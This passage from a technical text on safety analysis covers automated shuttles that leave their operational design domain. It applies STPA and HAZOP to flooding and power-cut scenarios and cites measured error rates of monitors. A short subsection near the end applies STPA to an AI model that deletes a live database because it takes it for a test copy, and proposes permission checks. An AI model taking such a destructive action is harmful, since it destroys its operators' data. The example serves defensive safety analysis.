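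The 25 m in the shuttle example is invented, and good figures for water are scarce. *FRED* (2026), which presents a data set of flooded roads, describes water detection as a long-standing problem with little public data. One of the main benchmarks, a set of 985 puddle images, became inaccessible when its host closed. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) calls current perception systems largely blind to standing water and unable to estimate its depth. The Waymo recall is evidence against "largely blind" for at least one fleet, because the car detected the water, but only as *potentially* untraversable. The shuttle needs a depth estimate, since 4 cm and 30 cm of brown water can look the same from the road.

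### Measured errors in monitors

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, measured how often production cars indicate that they can no longer detect the lane markings. Over 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models from three manufacturers, they compared the lane status on the dashboard with the confidence of a separate vision system viewing the same road and with the driver's steering. They did not know the true state of the markings in each second, so they estimated each signal's error rate statistically from the pattern of agreement among the three.

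The dashboard reported a lost lane in only 47% (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%) of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive, and in 16% of the other seconds. It gave no warning in half of the low-confidence episodes lasting at least two seconds. When it did warn, it usually did so at once, so the weakness belongs in the accuracy column of the grid rather than under timing. The dashboard missed 50% of the episodes in Toyotas and 54% in Hyundais, but only 10% in Hondas (the sample included just one Honda model).

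Yang and colleagues also provide the arithmetic for the holding column. The share of time that a status spends on "not detected" settles at

share = loss rate / (loss rate + recovery rate)

where the loss rate is how often it switches to "not detected" and the recovery rate is how often it switches back. A domain monitor that reports "outside" for 10% of each hour might do so in one stretch of six minutes or in sixty stretches of six seconds, and the second pattern could mean 120 changes of control, one at the start and one at the end of each stretch. Toyota's status reported a lost lane *less* often on faded markings than on clear ones (21% of seconds against 31%), apparently because it recovered faster. Developers should therefore record how often a monitor switches and how long it holds each state.

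These are driver assistance systems with a person at the wheel, and the recordings come from a collection of difficult driving, so the figures do not carry over to a driverless shuttle. They are still a reason to ask for any monitor's miss rate before relying on the absence of an alert.

In tests of research monitors, detecting more failures or anomalies also meant more false alarms. *TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor that watches a 3D object detector for failures. When set to catch half of the failures, its best version had a false-alarm rate of 24%. The rate rose to 64% when it was set to catch 90% of failures, and to 76% at 95%. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) starts from the number of false alarms that a fleet operator can review. Its monitor found 23.4% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 52.9% at 5%.

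A 5% false alarm rate is too high if anomalies are rare. Suppose that one in every 1,000 stretches of driving is anomalous. In 100,000 stretches, the monitor would find 53 of the 100 anomalies and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real. The shuttle's single remote assistant would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

Both monitors look for perception failures or unusual data, which is not the same as detecting the edge of a design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the limits set for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data used to train its learned components. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes conditions inside the domain that the learned model covers poorly. In such conditions, an anomaly monitor could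 raise an alarm while the shuttle was still in its domain. It could also miss the flood at the underpass if the water looked enough like the wet roads in its training data.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, come closer to the actual task. They tested four vision-language models as "ODD sensors", without training them for the job. Their own image set covers 232 concepts, including road markings, scenery and weather, with ten images each. On this set they measured only recall, the share of images in which a model named the labelled concept. Recall does not count false alarms, so a model that reported flooding on every road would have perfect recall for flooding. Most of the images also show daytime scenes, which makes them a poor guide to excursion B. A second test, on a public set of street images, includes precision, which does reflect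 false alarms.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests a perception monitor and assumes that a separate monitor already detects when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). It measures the hazard that remains with the perception monitor in place and the service lost to its interventions. Both measures would work equally well for an ODD monitor.

Developers can keep measuring once the system is in service. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) suggests tracking the false-negative rate for snowfall as an ongoing check on the safety argument. However, a shuttle that fails to detect snow also fails to log it, so someone has to compare the log with an independent record, such as data from a roadside weather station, much as Yang and colleagues used a second vision system.

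### Four states and twelve transitions

For Activity 24, Hawkins and colleagues adapt a model from earlier work by John Birch and others. The system is either operating autonomously or not, and either inside or outside its domain, which gives four states. Each state can lead to the other three, so there are twelve transitions. The table summarises their assessment of each transition. For the shuttle, "manual" includes driving by the remote assistant.

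| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous, inside | – | An excursion begins; higher risk | Safe if the handover succeeds in time | Safe if the handover succeeds in time |
| 2. Autonomous, outside | Should be safe | – | Should be safe | Should be safe |
| 3. Manual, inside | Normal | Should never happen | – | Should be safe |
| 4. Manual, outside | Normal | Should never happen | Should be safe | – |

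Both forbidden transitions end in state 2, where the shuttle starts driving itself outside its domain. It goes from state 4 to state 2 if the assistant steers it through one dark junction and then hands back control while the next is also dark. It goes from state 3 to state 2 if she hands back control on dry road just as it reaches the flood.

The diagram that accompanies the model in the SACE guidance labels only eight transitions. It omits the four in which the system changes mode and crosses the boundary at the same time (1 to 4, 4 to 1, 2 to 3 and 3 to 2). An analyst could break each of these into two steps, but the table is the better starting point because a team that used the diagram as its checklist would find only one of the two forbidden transitions.

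Autonomous operation should never start outside the design domain, but the analyst still has to find out what enforces this requirement. The obvious safeguard is a lock that prevents autonomous operation from starting unless the domain monitor reports "inside", which works only if the monitor is correct. If the monitor relies on the rain sensor, the lock will open as soon as the rain stops, while the underpass is still flooded.

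Hawkins and colleagues expect the move from 2 to 4 to be safe because it ends high-risk autonomous operation. That expectation needs the same scrutiny, because in excursion B the move depends on an assistant who may have nine other shuttles waiting.

The model also records where the system is, but not what the monitor has detected. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how a vehicle near a fixed limit, such as a network delay of 250 ms, could move in and out of its domain many times without detecting any of the crossings. If a fault then occurred while the vehicle was outside, its ability to stop safely might depend on luck. State 2 is therefore worth splitting into unrecognised and recognised parts for hazard analysis. The shuttle cannot begin its fallback behaviour in the unrecognised part, and the delay in the stopping calculation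 adds to the time it spends there.

The split also separates two defects that need different repairs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars had passed ramp closure signs without recognising them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes, which Waymo attributes to a failure to recognise the zone "and/or" software that prioritised avoiding other hazards. Better recognition would not correct the software's priorities. Waymo does not state whether such zones were outside the domain, but the analysis is the same either way.

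Part of Waymo's remedy is to make the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The car can then respond earlier than if it waited to be certain, and a false alarm delays the car by a few seconds instead of causing an emergency stop. Similarly, the shuttle could slow to 24 km/h at the first sign of water. It would also need a rule to stop unless something confirmed that the water was shallow, because slowing down was not enough for the car in the flood recall.

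## Applying STPA: unsafe commands and false beliefs about the environment

In STPA, the analyst starts from an unsafe command, such as the command to keep driving at issue in Waymo's flood recall, and works back to the reasons for it, of which poor sensing is only one.

In STPA, the analyst defines losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out the loss scenarios that could lead to them. All four steps apply unchanged when a system leaves its design domain, but at each one the analyst can easily assume, without noticing, that the system is still inside it.

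### Step 1: losses and hazards

The people with a stake in the system first agree on the losses they want to prevent. For the shuttle, these might be:

- L-1: death or injury of anyone in or near the shuttle
- L-2: damage to the shuttle or other property
- L-3: stranded passengers or a blocked road.

Hazards come next. Leveson and Thomas restrict them to states of the system that its designers can do something about, which rules out the weather. In their aviation example, the hazard is the effect of bad weather on the aircraft, because engineers can route the aircraft round a storm or build it to withstand one. "The underpass is flooded" fails the same test. The shuttle's developers cannot drain the underpass, but they can keep the shuttle out of it. Three hazards cover most of what could go wrong:

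- H-1: The shuttle is too close to a person, vehicle or object to avoid hitting it (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The shuttle is in water, or on a surface, where it cannot steer or brake effectively (L-1, L-2, L-3).
- H-3: The shuttle is standing where traffic may hit it or where passengers cannot get out safely (L-1, L-2, L-3).

None of these mentions a domain limit. If H-1 read "the shuttle is closer than its stopping distance on wet tarmac", the analyst would have built the domain into the hazard, and a shuttle on snow could keep that distance and still slide into someone.

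"The shuttle is outside its design domain" is better left out of the list of hazards, though some analysts will want to add it as a fourth. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it does not specify what is wrong, and "outside the domain" is nearly as vague, since it covers harmless excursions as well as lethal ones. Analysts also invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, and this one would become "the shuttle must never be outside its domain". That would be a bad constraint, because a shuttle that lost its remote connection halfway over a tram crossing would violate it by driving clear of the tracks.

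Leveson and Thomas also allow a second form of constraint, which assumes the hazard has already occurred. For H-2, it could be "If the shuttle enters deep water, it must detect this, and the passengers must be able to leave." Teams analyzing operation inside the domain may treat such constraints as an afterthought. They matter more for excursions because the system cannot avoid some excursions, such as those caused by a flash flood.

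### Step 2: the control structure

In a control structure diagram, commands point down and feedback points up. The diagram shows functions instead of wiring, so organisations can appear in it alongside software. To cover excursions, the team needs to include not only the vehicle but also the domain monitor, the remote assistant, the dispatcher and any outside service that has information about conditions on the route.

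Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback from responsibilities. The analyst lists what each controller is responsible for, what it has to know to do that, and where that knowledge comes from. The result below for the shuttle assumes that the domain monitor can lock and unlock autonomous driving.

| Controller | Commands | Has to know | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Sends shuttles out; closes roads on their map | Which parts of the route are outside the domain | Weather forecast; the council's flood reports |
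| Remote assistant | Approves a manoeuvre; takes over one shuttle | What is around that shuttle now | Camera pictures over the mobile network |
| Domain monitor | Locks or unlocks autonomous driving | Whether every domain limit holds | Rain sensor, cameras, map |
| Driving function | Continue, stop, resume | Where it can drive, what others will do, how the shuttle will respond | Cameras, wheel speeds, the monitor's verdict |

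The table shows that the dispatcher, the assistant and the monitor could each keep the shuttle out of the flooded underpass, but none of them reliably receives the depth of the water. The dispatcher knows about the flood only if someone has reported it to the council. The assistant sees the water only if the shuttle sends her a request for help, which it won't do if its monitor reports nothing unusual.

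The council and the electricity company belong in the diagram as sources of information, because they have no authority over the shuttle. An arrow from the council to the dispatcher means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that the diagram does not imply that anybody sends a report on time or obeys a command.

Teams may disagree about whether the monitor is a controller. If it only passes a verdict to the driving function, that verdict is arguably feedback. Leveson and Thomas regard confusing commands with feedback as mostly harmless, since the analyst will examine missing or late commands in step 3 and missing or late feedback in step 4.

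A more serious limitation for excursions is that control structures usually leave out physical relationships, such as how close two components are, how a fire would spread, or which components share an electricity supply. In excursion B, the diagram shows the effects of the power cut as separate arrows with nothing linking them, so the team still needs its list of shared causes.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

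An *unsafe control action* (UCA) is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas write it in five parts:

`<source> <type> <control action> <context> <link to hazards>`

The type is one of four wrong ways to handle a command: withholding it, giving it, mistiming it, or holding it for the wrong duration. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's automatic brake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff. The command is dangerous because the aircraft is taking off; engineers would never have provided a command that was always dangerous.

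For an excursion, the context has to state the true condition outside the domain, whatever the controller believes. "The driving function resumes when it wrongly takes the road to be dry" already contains a cause, and an analyst who starts there will look for faults in that one belief. "The driving function resumes when the underpass ahead holds 30 cm of water" leaves all the causes open, including the possibility that the shuttle detects the water and goes anyway.

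The next table shows how the four types apply to three commands from the driving function in excursion A. "Continue" keeps the shuttle moving along its route, "stop" brings it to a standstill and holds it there, and "resume" is a single command to start moving.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | UCA-1: when the shuttle is past the deepest water and the way out is clear (H-3) | UCA-2: when the water ahead is 30 cm deep (H-2) | UCA-3: before an oncoming vehicle in its lane has left the underpass (H-1) | UCA-4: held beyond the last point, 34 m from the water, at which the shuttle could still stop (H-2) |
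| Stop | UCA-5: when a car ahead is reversing out of the water towards it (H-1) | UCA-6: when the shuttle is already in the water and could drive out (H-3) | UCA-7: only 25 m from the water, at 30 km/h (H-2) | UCA-8: released while the shuttle stands on the slope down to the water (H-2) |
| Resume | UCA-9: when the water has drained and the shuttle is blocking the lane (H-3) | UCA-10: at a stop after the storm, when the underpass ahead holds 30 cm of water (H-2) | UCA-11: before passengers who are getting out have moved clear (H-1) | Not applicable to a single command |

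Excursion B would need its own table. One entry would be UCA-12, in which the remote assistant, who is human, approves a crossing at a dark junction when a pedestrian is on the road in front of the shuttle (H-1). STPA does not distinguish between human and automated controllers at this step.

In three entries (UCA-1, UCA-6 and UCA-9), standing still is the dangerous choice. A team whose only plan for excursions is to stop should look at these first.

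Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, the team cannot delete UCA-10 just because the dispatcher can close the underpass on the map. STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work, and this one depends on a flood report that may arrive an hour late.

They also describe the four types as "provably complete". This claim covers the ways a command can be wrong, but not the contexts in which it might be given. A team could work through all four types for a dry road without ever considering water on the road.

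### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst explains how each UCA could occur. Leveson and Thomas give four kinds of cause: the controller fails, its decision rules are inadequate, it receives an unsafe command from another controller, or its *process model* is wrong. The process model is what the controller believes about the thing it controls and its surroundings. In an excursion, the typical false belief is that the system is inside its design domain.

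The loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a well-known example of an accident caused by a false belief. The spacecraft's legs vibrated when they deployed, and their sensitive sensors registered a touchdown. The software then shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. In Thomas's STPA account, the unsafe control action was disabling the thrusters while the spacecraft was in the air, and the false belief behind it was that the spacecraft was on the ground. Engineers had expected the vibration, but the software requirements did not mention it.

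Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a process model goes wrong. For the shuttle's monitor in excursion A, they could be:

- The monitor receives wrong information, because the council's report lists the underpass as open.
- It receives correct information and misinterprets it. The rain sensor rightly reports no rain, and the monitor concludes that the road is within limits.
- The information arrives late or never arrives. A depth gauge loses its connection, and the monitor goes on using a reading from before the storm.
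- The information does not exist, because nothing measures the depth.

The shuttle as designed has the second and fourth problems. If the developer fixes the fourth by installing a gauge, the third becomes possible, so the team then has to repeat the analysis.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake at this step is to write a list of single factors, such as "sensor failure" and "delayed data". A list hides the way in which factors combine. The analyst should write a connected account, from the state of the world to the hazard. For UCA-10, it could be:

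> The shuttle is waiting at a stop. The storm ended twenty minutes ago, and the underpass ahead holds 30 cm of water. The driving function gives "resume" (UCA-10) because the monitor's verdict is "inside". The verdict is "inside" because the rain sensor correctly reads zero and nothing measures water on the road. The dispatcher has not closed the underpass because the council has not yet received a report. The shuttle drives into water in which it cannot steer or brake effectively (H-2).

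Inverting the UCA gives a first constraint, that the driving function must not resume towards the underpass while it holds more than 5 cm of water. The shuttle cannot meet this constraint because it has no way to determine the depth. The scenario leads to a more useful one: *the monitor must treat the underpass as outside the domain unless it has a recent measurement showing 5 cm of water or less.* The monitor then keeps the shuttle out by default instead of waiting for evidence of a flood. Unlike a rule that closes the underpass after heavy rain, this constraint also covers flooding from a burst main in dry weather. However, a broken gauge also closes the route.

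Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues describe a similar default in their mine tunnel. The safety controller continuously sends a "safe to operate" signal and commands an emergency stop by ceasing to send it, so the machines also stop if the controller fails. The shuttle can use the same principle for entering the underpass, but not in every situation, because stopping immediately whenever a signal disappears could leave it in the water or on the tram tracks.

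The scenario for UCA-12 has several causes, all produced by the same power cut:

The shuttle has stopped at a dark junction and sent a request for help. The remote assistant approves the crossing while a pedestrian is on the road in front of the shuttle (UCA-12). Her screen shows an empty road because the overloaded mobile network delivers pictures four seconds late, and four seconds ago the pedestrian was still on the pavement. Other shuttles are waiting for her, and she does not notice the time on the picture. The driving function treats her approval as proof that the way is clear. The shuttle moves off and comes too close to the pedestrian to stop (H-1).

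At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian covers 5.6 metres in those four seconds. If the shuttle's path begins 3 metres from the kerb, an approval is out of date about two seconds after the camera takes the picture (3 / 1.4 = 2.1). Even over a good network, the assistant could hardly look, decide and reply in that time. It is better to constrain the shuttle, because telling the assistant not to approve a crossing when someone is on it would rely on the person with the oldest view of the road. The constraint is: *the driving function must confirm for itself, at the moment it moves off, that nobody is in its path, and must treat an approval only as permission to try.* If the shuttle's cameras cannot confirm this on an unlit street, it has to stay where it is. It must therefore already have stopped before the junction and out of the way of traffic, or the new constraint will lead to H-3.

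A loss can also occur when the vehicle does not carry out a correct command. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft that applies its brakes on a wet runway but does not slow down because its wheels are riding on a film of water. Such cases deserve extra attention in an excursion because engineers have tested the brakes and tyres only for conditions inside the domain.

Suppose that mud on the slope to the underpass limits the shuttle's braking to 1 m/s², half the value assumed so far. Stopping from 30 km/h then takes about 51 metres (16.7 during the delay and 34.7 while braking). A shuttle that begins its stop 34 metres from the water will still be moving when it reaches the water. Its monitor may have recognised the flood, but the belief about how the shuttle itself would respond was false. Leveson and Thomas count such beliefs as part of the process model too.

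### Mapping the results to ISO 21448

Road vehicle developers usually have to present their findings in the terms of ISO 21448, which covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). The standard mentions STPA as a suitable technique but uses different vocabulary. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem et al., 2025) matches the two vocabularies term by term. It takes its STPA definitions from the handbook and from J3307, SAE's cross-industry STPA standard, published in March 2025. Its example is an automated people mover stopping at a bus stop, and the last column below adds the shuttle.

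| ISO 21448 | STPA | Bus stop | Shuttle, excursion A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss | Injuries in a collision | Passengers injured in the water |
| Hazard | Hazard | The vehicle is too close to a pedestrian | The shuttle is in water where it cannot steer or brake effectively |
| Scenario condition | Context of the UCA | A person is waiting at the stop | The underpass holds 30 cm of water |
| Hazardous behaviour | UCA, at vehicle level | The vehicle leaves its lane and drives over the kerb | The shuttle moves off towards the underpass |
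| Triggering condition | Causal factor | Snow covers the kerb | Water remains after the rain has stopped |
| Functional insufficiency | Causal factor | The designers did not allow for covered kerbs | The monitor has no measure of depth |

The match is imperfect in three places. ISO 21448 covers only physical injury, so L-2 and L-3 fall outside it. An STPA command can be issued at any level of the control structure, while hazardous behaviour belongs to the vehicle as a whole. UCA-12 is therefore not a hazardous behaviour, because the assistant's approval does not itself move the shuttle, but the shuttle moving off in response would be one. "Causal factor" is broader than the corresponding ISO terms, "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency", so Ahlbrecht and colleagues require each loss scenario to name at least one of each.

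Excursions complicate the analysis because one condition can play two roles. At the bus stop, the snow and the waiting passenger play separate roles. In excursion A, the water makes moving off dangerous and is also part of the reason the shuttle does it. A team filling in an ISO 21448 form should enter the water in both places because the remedies differ. A pump would remove the dangerous condition, and a gauge would correct the false belief.

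Ahlbrecht and colleagues also add two steps before the STPA. They first specify the intended behaviour as a graph that runs from conditions such as a road sign, through inferred facts such as "this bus stop is valid", to a manoeuvre such as "keep lane and stop". They then apply keywords to the manoeuvres and conditions to find deviations, a technique based on HAZOP.

STPA was applied to U-Shift, a concept vehicle that the German Aerospace Center is developing, at a real bus stop in Braunschweig. If the manoeuvre is "provided incorrectly", the vehicle could leave its lane and mount the pavement where people are waiting. If the valid bus stop is "not provided", the vehicle could halt where no driver behind expects it to, causing a rear-end collision. The analysis traced the lane departure to the snow-covered kerb and the designers' assumption about road infrastructure. The control structure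 also included a teleoperator, with a recorded assumption about how many vehicles that person supervises. A team analysing excursion B would want to question that assumption.

The same technique could generate excursion B directly, because a graph for the shuttle would contain the fact "the signal is working", and negating it gives the dark junction. The technique would not generate excursion A unless somebody had put the state of the road surface into the graph.

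The bus-stop case shows that the steps fit together and that an engineer can trace a cause in the software to a hazard in the street. Ahlbrecht and colleagues chose a simple example and do not claim that the approach scales. They also did not run an ordinary STPA on the same bus stop, so the case does not show how much the extra steps add.

### Where the contexts come from

The main criticism of STPA for this purpose is that it offers no procedure for finding contexts. Leveson and Thomas invite the analyst to use any relevant condition, so the quality of the result depends on who does the analysis. Ahlbrecht and colleagues make this criticism explicitly, arguing that even Thomas's doctoral thesis, which shows how to combine many context variables in one analysis, does not explain in detail how to derive them.

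The design domain is an obvious source of contexts. Ahlbrecht and colleagues describe two studies that use it this way. In a safety framework for automated driving, Oldoni and Khastgir analyse the operational design domain to derive critical scenarios and then apply STPA to them. Nakashima, Kureta and Khastgir refine the combination for autonomous ships. To apply the idea to excursions, an analyst has to use conditions just beyond the domain's permitted values. The inside/outside table lists these conditions, and each row in which the two sides differ can become a context.

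The mining study by Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues shows what happens without that step. They turned the domain checklist for their tunnel into requirements on the machines and the traffic system, and used these as assumptions in the STPA. The analysis covered a safety controller that must stop the autonomous machines when a manned machine enters their zone. The controller's two commands led to nine UCAs and nine safety requirements, and examining the causes behind just one of those requirements added six more.

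That closer look revealed a gap in the controller's process model. The controller cannot determine whether the situation is safe when a zone is in non-autonomous mode with an empty lane and an occupied passing place. An autonomous machine in the passing place might be about to pull out in front of a manned one. Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues responded with requirements on the speed of the autonomous machines.

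However, Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues do not analyse their domain-based assumptions. Their STPA does not cover what the controller should do about a driver on foot, whom the domain excludes, and they leave behaviour outside the domain to future work. An analyst can recover the missing cases by negating each assumption and using the negation as a context, as in "the safety controller does not give the stop command when a driver is on foot in the tunnel".

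Accident records are another source. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, written for the US Department of Transportation, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analysed a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur" for motorway driving. They combined Thorn and colleagues' domain taxonomy, the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 and the coding manuals of a US database of fatal crashes into a list of 210 variables to prompt the analysts. The list includes both of the shuttle's excursions, as "surface under water" and "traffic controls not functioning properly", although Khastgir's taxonomy has no attribute for the second.

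Becker and colleagues used HAZOP and STPA to identify four vehicle-level hazards: leaving the lane or road, changing into an occupied lane, stopping partway through a lane change, and interfering with a more important safety system. They then used known sensor and software limitations and STPA scenarios to identify 81 triggering events, of which 59 concerned the limits of the system and 22 concerned foreseeable misuse or problems between the driver and the system. They proposed 126 countermeasures.

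The crash data led Becker and colleagues to some events that a sensor specialist might have missed. Where lane markings are missing, for example, such a system may follow the vehicle ahead, which may be swerving. Crosswinds and black ice are invisible to a camera. Becker and colleagues suggest comparing the path that the software planned with the path that the car actually took. This is a promising check for excursions because it can reveal an unfamiliar condition that no sensor recognises through its effect on the vehicle, although only once the car has begun to slide.

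The study was done on paper for an imaginary system, without simulation or testing, so the 81 events are candidates, not confirmed defects. Becker and colleagues also doubt that any analysis would capture every triggering event. Crash records are also biased, since they mostly describe what goes wrong for human drivers. They are unlikely to have a code for a reflection in a large mirror, which few people would mistake for open road.

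### Keeping the output to a workable size

The other common complaint is that STPA produces too much output. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) covers a single driving function, but its appendices fill a separate volume, with one set of tables for assessing UCAs and another for linking them to hazards.

Excursions make this worse. The shuttle's three commands have eleven applicable cells in the table above. Leveson and Thomas's reasons for a UCA, counted with their subdivisions, come to nine. The simple count of twelve domain attributes gave 298 single, double and triple excursions. A team that worked through all of these would face:

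298 × 11 × 9 = 29,502

possible causes for one controller. At five minutes each, that is about 2,460 hours.

Leveson and Thomas generally handle complexity by starting at an abstract level and adding detail where it is needed. For contexts, this means grouping excursions by what they change for the controller. Most of the 298 excursions make the road ahead impassable, make other road users behave in ways the shuttle cannot predict, cut the shuttle off from help, or do some combination of these. Using only these three contexts reduces the count to 3 × 11 × 9 = 297, or about 25 hours' work. The team can then return to particular conditions when a cause depends on them. For example, deep water and black ice both make a road impassable, but a camera fails to recognise them for different reasons. An excursion that fits none of the groups could be overlooked, so someone should check the original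 list against the groups.

The handbook sets no fixed wording for scenarios. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for them, similar to the five-part form for UCAs, to help newcomers who get stuck at this step and reviewers who are looking for gaps. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) reports that the approach has been under test for eight years, including in nuclear power. The structure does more to reveal missing scenarios than to reduce their number, and it reveals them only for the contexts that the team has included.

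Analysts still need to prioritise the findings on a shorter list. The STPA guide from VTT, a Finnish research organisation, treats prioritisation as an extension to the basic method. Leveson and Thomas rank findings by the losses they lead to, but this does not help much with the shuttle because all three of its hazards can lead to death or injury. Ranking by probability does not help much at an early stage either. Leveson reports that teams on real projects often dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even though plausible scenarios led to them, and she cites research showing that people are very bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events.

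Two other criteria suit excursions better. Scenarios in which no feedback could correct the false belief should come first, because the shuttle will continue until it hits something or stalls. UCA-10 is one of these, whereas in UCA-9 the dispatcher will soon hear about a shuttle blocking an open road. Next, the team can favour constraints that address several entries. A depth reading that reaches the shuttle well before the underpass would address UCA-2, UCA-4, UCA-7 and UCA-10. It would not address UCA-8, in which the shuttle rolls down the slope. UCA-8 needs only a parking brake, but ranking by these criteria could delay that fix for months.

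### General-purpose AI models

An analyst can apply the same steps to a general-purpose AI model that acts through software. Suppose a company lets such a model maintain its databases. The controllers are the model, the engineer who assigns its tasks and the system that grants it permissions. One UCA is "the model gives the delete command when the database is the live one", and a likely cause is a process model in which the database is a test copy. This closely resembles the shuttle's false "inside", so the remedy is similar. The permission system should require proof that a database is a copy before it allows a deletion. The analysis is harder than for the shuttle in two ways. A general-purpose model usually has no stated design domain from which to derive contexts, so the analyst must set a boundary for each use. Its beliefs are also not variables that an engineer wrote and can read, so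 the analyst can name a belief that would explain a command but may have no direct way to check whether the model holds it.

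## Applying HAZOP: guide words for functions, sensing and surroundings

STPA lists four ways a command can go wrong but has no procedure for finding the conditions that make a command dangerous. HAZOP uses single-word prompts, such as "more" and "late", which a team can apply to those conditions as easily as to a command.

### How a study runs

IEC 61882, the international guide to HAZOP, describes a study that a team carries out in meetings. A leader chooses the questions, people who design, operate or maintain the system answer them, and a recorder fills in a worksheet. For the shuttle, the people answering might be a perception engineer, a dispatcher, a remote assistant and someone who knows the town's drainage.

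1. The team picks an *element*, a part of the system small enough to discuss at one go. In a chemical plant it might be a pipe. For the shuttle it might be braking for a red light.
2. The designer states the *design intent*, which is what the element should do.
3. The leader combines the element with a guide word, and the team works out what deviation that would be.
4. If the deviation is credible, the team records its causes, its consequences and the safeguards already in place.
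5. If the safeguards look inadequate, the team agrees an action and names someone to carry it out.

The leader then moves to the next word. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) lists the standard's eleven guide words, and the table adds the shuttle's red light to them.

| Guide word | Meaning | Braking for a red light |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | The shuttle does not brake |
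| More | Too much | It brakes hard enough to throw a passenger |
| Less | Too little | It brakes gently and overruns the line |
| As well as | Something extra happens | It also unlocks the doors |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | It slows but does not stop |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | It accelerates |
| Other than | Something else happens | It turns into a side street |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | It stops 40 m short, on a crossing |
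| Late | Too late by the clock | It stops in the junction |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | It opens the doors before it has stopped |
| After | Too late in the sequence | Its brake lights come on after it has stopped |

The team has to interpret each guide word for the quantity it is applied to. In a sample table from Dogramadzi and colleagues, "none" applied to pressure means a vacuum, while temperature has entries only for "more" and "less". Software engineers often use a shorter set called SHARD, from the University of York: omission, commission, early, late, coarse and subtle. A "coarse" error is a value that the software could detect as illegal, while a "subtle" error is a legal but wrong value.

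### A deviation needs an intent

In excursion A, the rain sensor correctly reads zero because no rain is falling. A team could apply all eleven guide words to the sensor's performance after the storm and find no deviation to record, even though the underpass holds 30 cm of water.

In Excursion B, the shuttle is meant to stop at red and go at green, but the signals at the junction now show neither. Nobody has specified what it should do in that case, so if it crosses at walking pace, nobody can say whether that is "less" than intended or "other than" intended. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, criticise failure-focused methods in general for not explicitly assessing whether the intended function is safe.

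The team therefore needs to establish an intent before it can apply the guide words. If the developers have specified fallback behaviour, the team can use that as the intent. Otherwise, it can write a provisional one, such as "at a dark junction, the shuttle stops before the line and requests help", and record the missing specification as an action.

Guide words test only departures from the provisional intent, but the intent itself may be dangerous. A twelfth prompt, "as intended", is worth adding so that the team also asks what happens if the shuttle does exactly what they have just written. At a dark junction, for example, all ten shuttles would stop and ask for help.

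Hawkins considers the interpretation of guide words decisive for HAZOP, but found little guidance on how to interpret them for autonomous driving. Published adaptations apply the guide words to the vehicle's functions, its sensor outputs, or its surroundings, and each covers a different part of the problem.

### Functions and manoeuvres

The most familiar adaptation of HAZOP treats each vehicle function as an element. Hawkins cites the lane-centring study for NHTSA, in which analysts applied seven guide words, including "intermittent" and "locked function", to 24 functions. From the 168 combinations, they identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. Hawkins notes that the results mostly concern malfunctioning components. An excursion can occur without a malfunction, so its analysis has to include the behaviour of the whole vehicle and the scene around it.

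Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) included the scene in their analysis, *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. The vehicle is a driverless truck that follows a maintenance crew along a motorway's hard shoulder and shields the workers from traffic. They drew a graph of the truck's skills, from following the leading vehicle down to its sensors and actuators, and chose separate keywords for perception, planning and action. For example, applying the planning keyword "physically not possible" to the turn rate of a planned path describes a truck that plans a turn it cannot make. They identified 37 malfunctions of 16 functions in this way.

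A database then combined the malfunctions with scenes. Each scene specified the road edges, the traffic, any object on the hard shoulder and the truck's speed. It also listed the road's width, the road's curvature and the weather as "valid" or "invalid", where "invalid" meant beyond the system's boundaries. The analysis could therefore include cases where the truck had no malfunction but was operating in conditions it was not designed for.

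The database generated 5,328 events for each of four operating modes. Automatic filters left between 344 and 377 events in each mode, and experts judged between 105 and 238 of those to be hazardous. In one hazardous event, the truck is following at 10 km/h and the software does not treat a person or animal on the hard shoulder as relevant.

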